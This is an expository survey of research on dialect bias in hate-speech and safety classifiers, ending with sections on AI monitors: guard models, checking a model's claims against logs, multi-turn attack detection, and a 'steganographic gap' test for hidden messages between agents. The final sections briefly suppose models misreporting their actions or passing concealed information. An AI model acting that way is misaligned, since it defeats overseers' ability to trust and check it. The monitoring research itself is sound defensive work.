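In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two large collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensive language, using word choice to estimate which tweets were in African American English. A classifier trained on one collection labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white speakers. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). An operator who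 checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served these speakers better.

The labels were part of the problem. In a separate experiment, raters judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told raters the dialect and asked them to consider it. The same words got different labels depending on what raters knew about the writer. The experiment can't show which ratings were right, and some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But a classifier trained on the original labels would learn any mistakes in them as if they were facts about harm.

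Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored texts in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average. Ghimire adds that applying a single threshold to everyone looks neutral but, because of this difference in scores, blocks people who write in African American English more often.

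Averages like these are evidence of bias only if the two groups of texts are equally harmful. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by having GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects. It then tested several filters, including the open filter NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI's service |
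|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged many more harmless prompts in some dialects, while OpenAI's service missed slightly more harmful ones in nearly every dialect. Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain NSFW-T's extra flags, because typing errors that changed the prompts about as much, as measured by a text-comparison model, moved its false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

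Some of the rewrites changed more than dialect, though. In one, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The harmless prompts in Chicano English, which had the most false alarms, had an average similarity of 0.61 to the originals, compared with 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. The similarity measure may handle dialect badly, and no native speakers checked the rewrites, so the exact size of the penalty is uncertain.

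To check whether the dialect prompts had kept their meaning, Kim and colleagues had another model translate them back into standard English. Two toxicity classifiers scored the translations almost the same as the originals. This suggests that translating text into standard English before scoring it could reduce dialect bias, although it might also erase meanings that only speakers of the dialect recognise.

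Better training data is another remedy. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on standard English, its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the difference, and even 1% of dialect text reduced it to 0.1 points. Like the contrastive training proposed for probes, this makes a misleading cue useless for predicting the label. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier may have reached its accuracy of close to 100% by learning to recognise the dataset. Real dialect text is also scarce. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove it.

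Guard models still have trouble with harmless text that resembles abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three guard models on cases such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. In English, the models flagged between 26% and 61% of these harmless texts. PolyGuard flagged the most, 61%, but missed only 0.7% of the hateful texts without slurs or insults. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models flagged 26% of the harmless texts and missed 8.6% of those hateful texts. Some of this difference comes from the models' thresholds, because PolyGuard was slightly better at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones (an AUC of 0.87 against 0.84). The models were built to judge requests to chatbots, so this was a hard test for them.

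Making a monitor less sensitive is a poor solution because it also protects people less. In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 29% of the harmless texts and missed 63% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was only 0.59, so no threshold could have fixed both problems. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, argue that monitors should judge what a message does instead of how it sounds. That is plausible, but they haven't yet tested a system built this way.

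### Checks that don't depend on wording

A monitor can't judge some messages from their words alone. In an example from Sabadin and colleagues, someone asks a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about their chats. The sender could be an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise. Information about the sender and the rest of the conversation might help a monitor tell which, but rewriting the message wouldn't. Using that information would reduce privacy, because the monitor would have to read more of people's ordinary conversations.

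A monitor can check factual claims against outside sources. If a model says it deleted a file because the user asked it to, the log will show whether the user did. This works equally well for blunt and polite explanations, but it would still miss true but misleading answers like Alice's.

When a model acts through tools, the monitor can judge the proposed action, as the guards in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark did. But whenever the right verdict depends on the user's request, the monitor still has to interpret it.

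Results can also mislead. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor on 6,000 conversations in which someone spread a harmful request over several messages. The monitor raised 829 alarms, and they counted 523 as false because the model never gave a harmful answer. But these conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so a monitor meant to detect intent may have been right to flag them.

Anwar and colleagues propose judging a message by how much it helps its recipient. They want to detect steganography, which hides information in ordinary-looking text. The recipient attempts a task with and without the message, and so does a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the improvements in their results, the steganographic gap is

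$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}}$$

Suppose the message raises the recipient's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the trusted agent's from 50% to 55%. The gap is 35 percentage points, so most of the recipient's gain came from something only the recipient could use. This comparison can work even if the message looks normal.

In controlled experiments, the gap varied with how strongly the researchers had encoded the information. Using the gap in practice would require a task with known answers and a second agent as capable as the recipient, since a weaker agent would benefit less even from an honest message. The test detects only hidden help. If a message openly explains how to do something harmful, both agents can use it and the gap is zero, so the operator still needs a monitor that evaluates the message's meaning.
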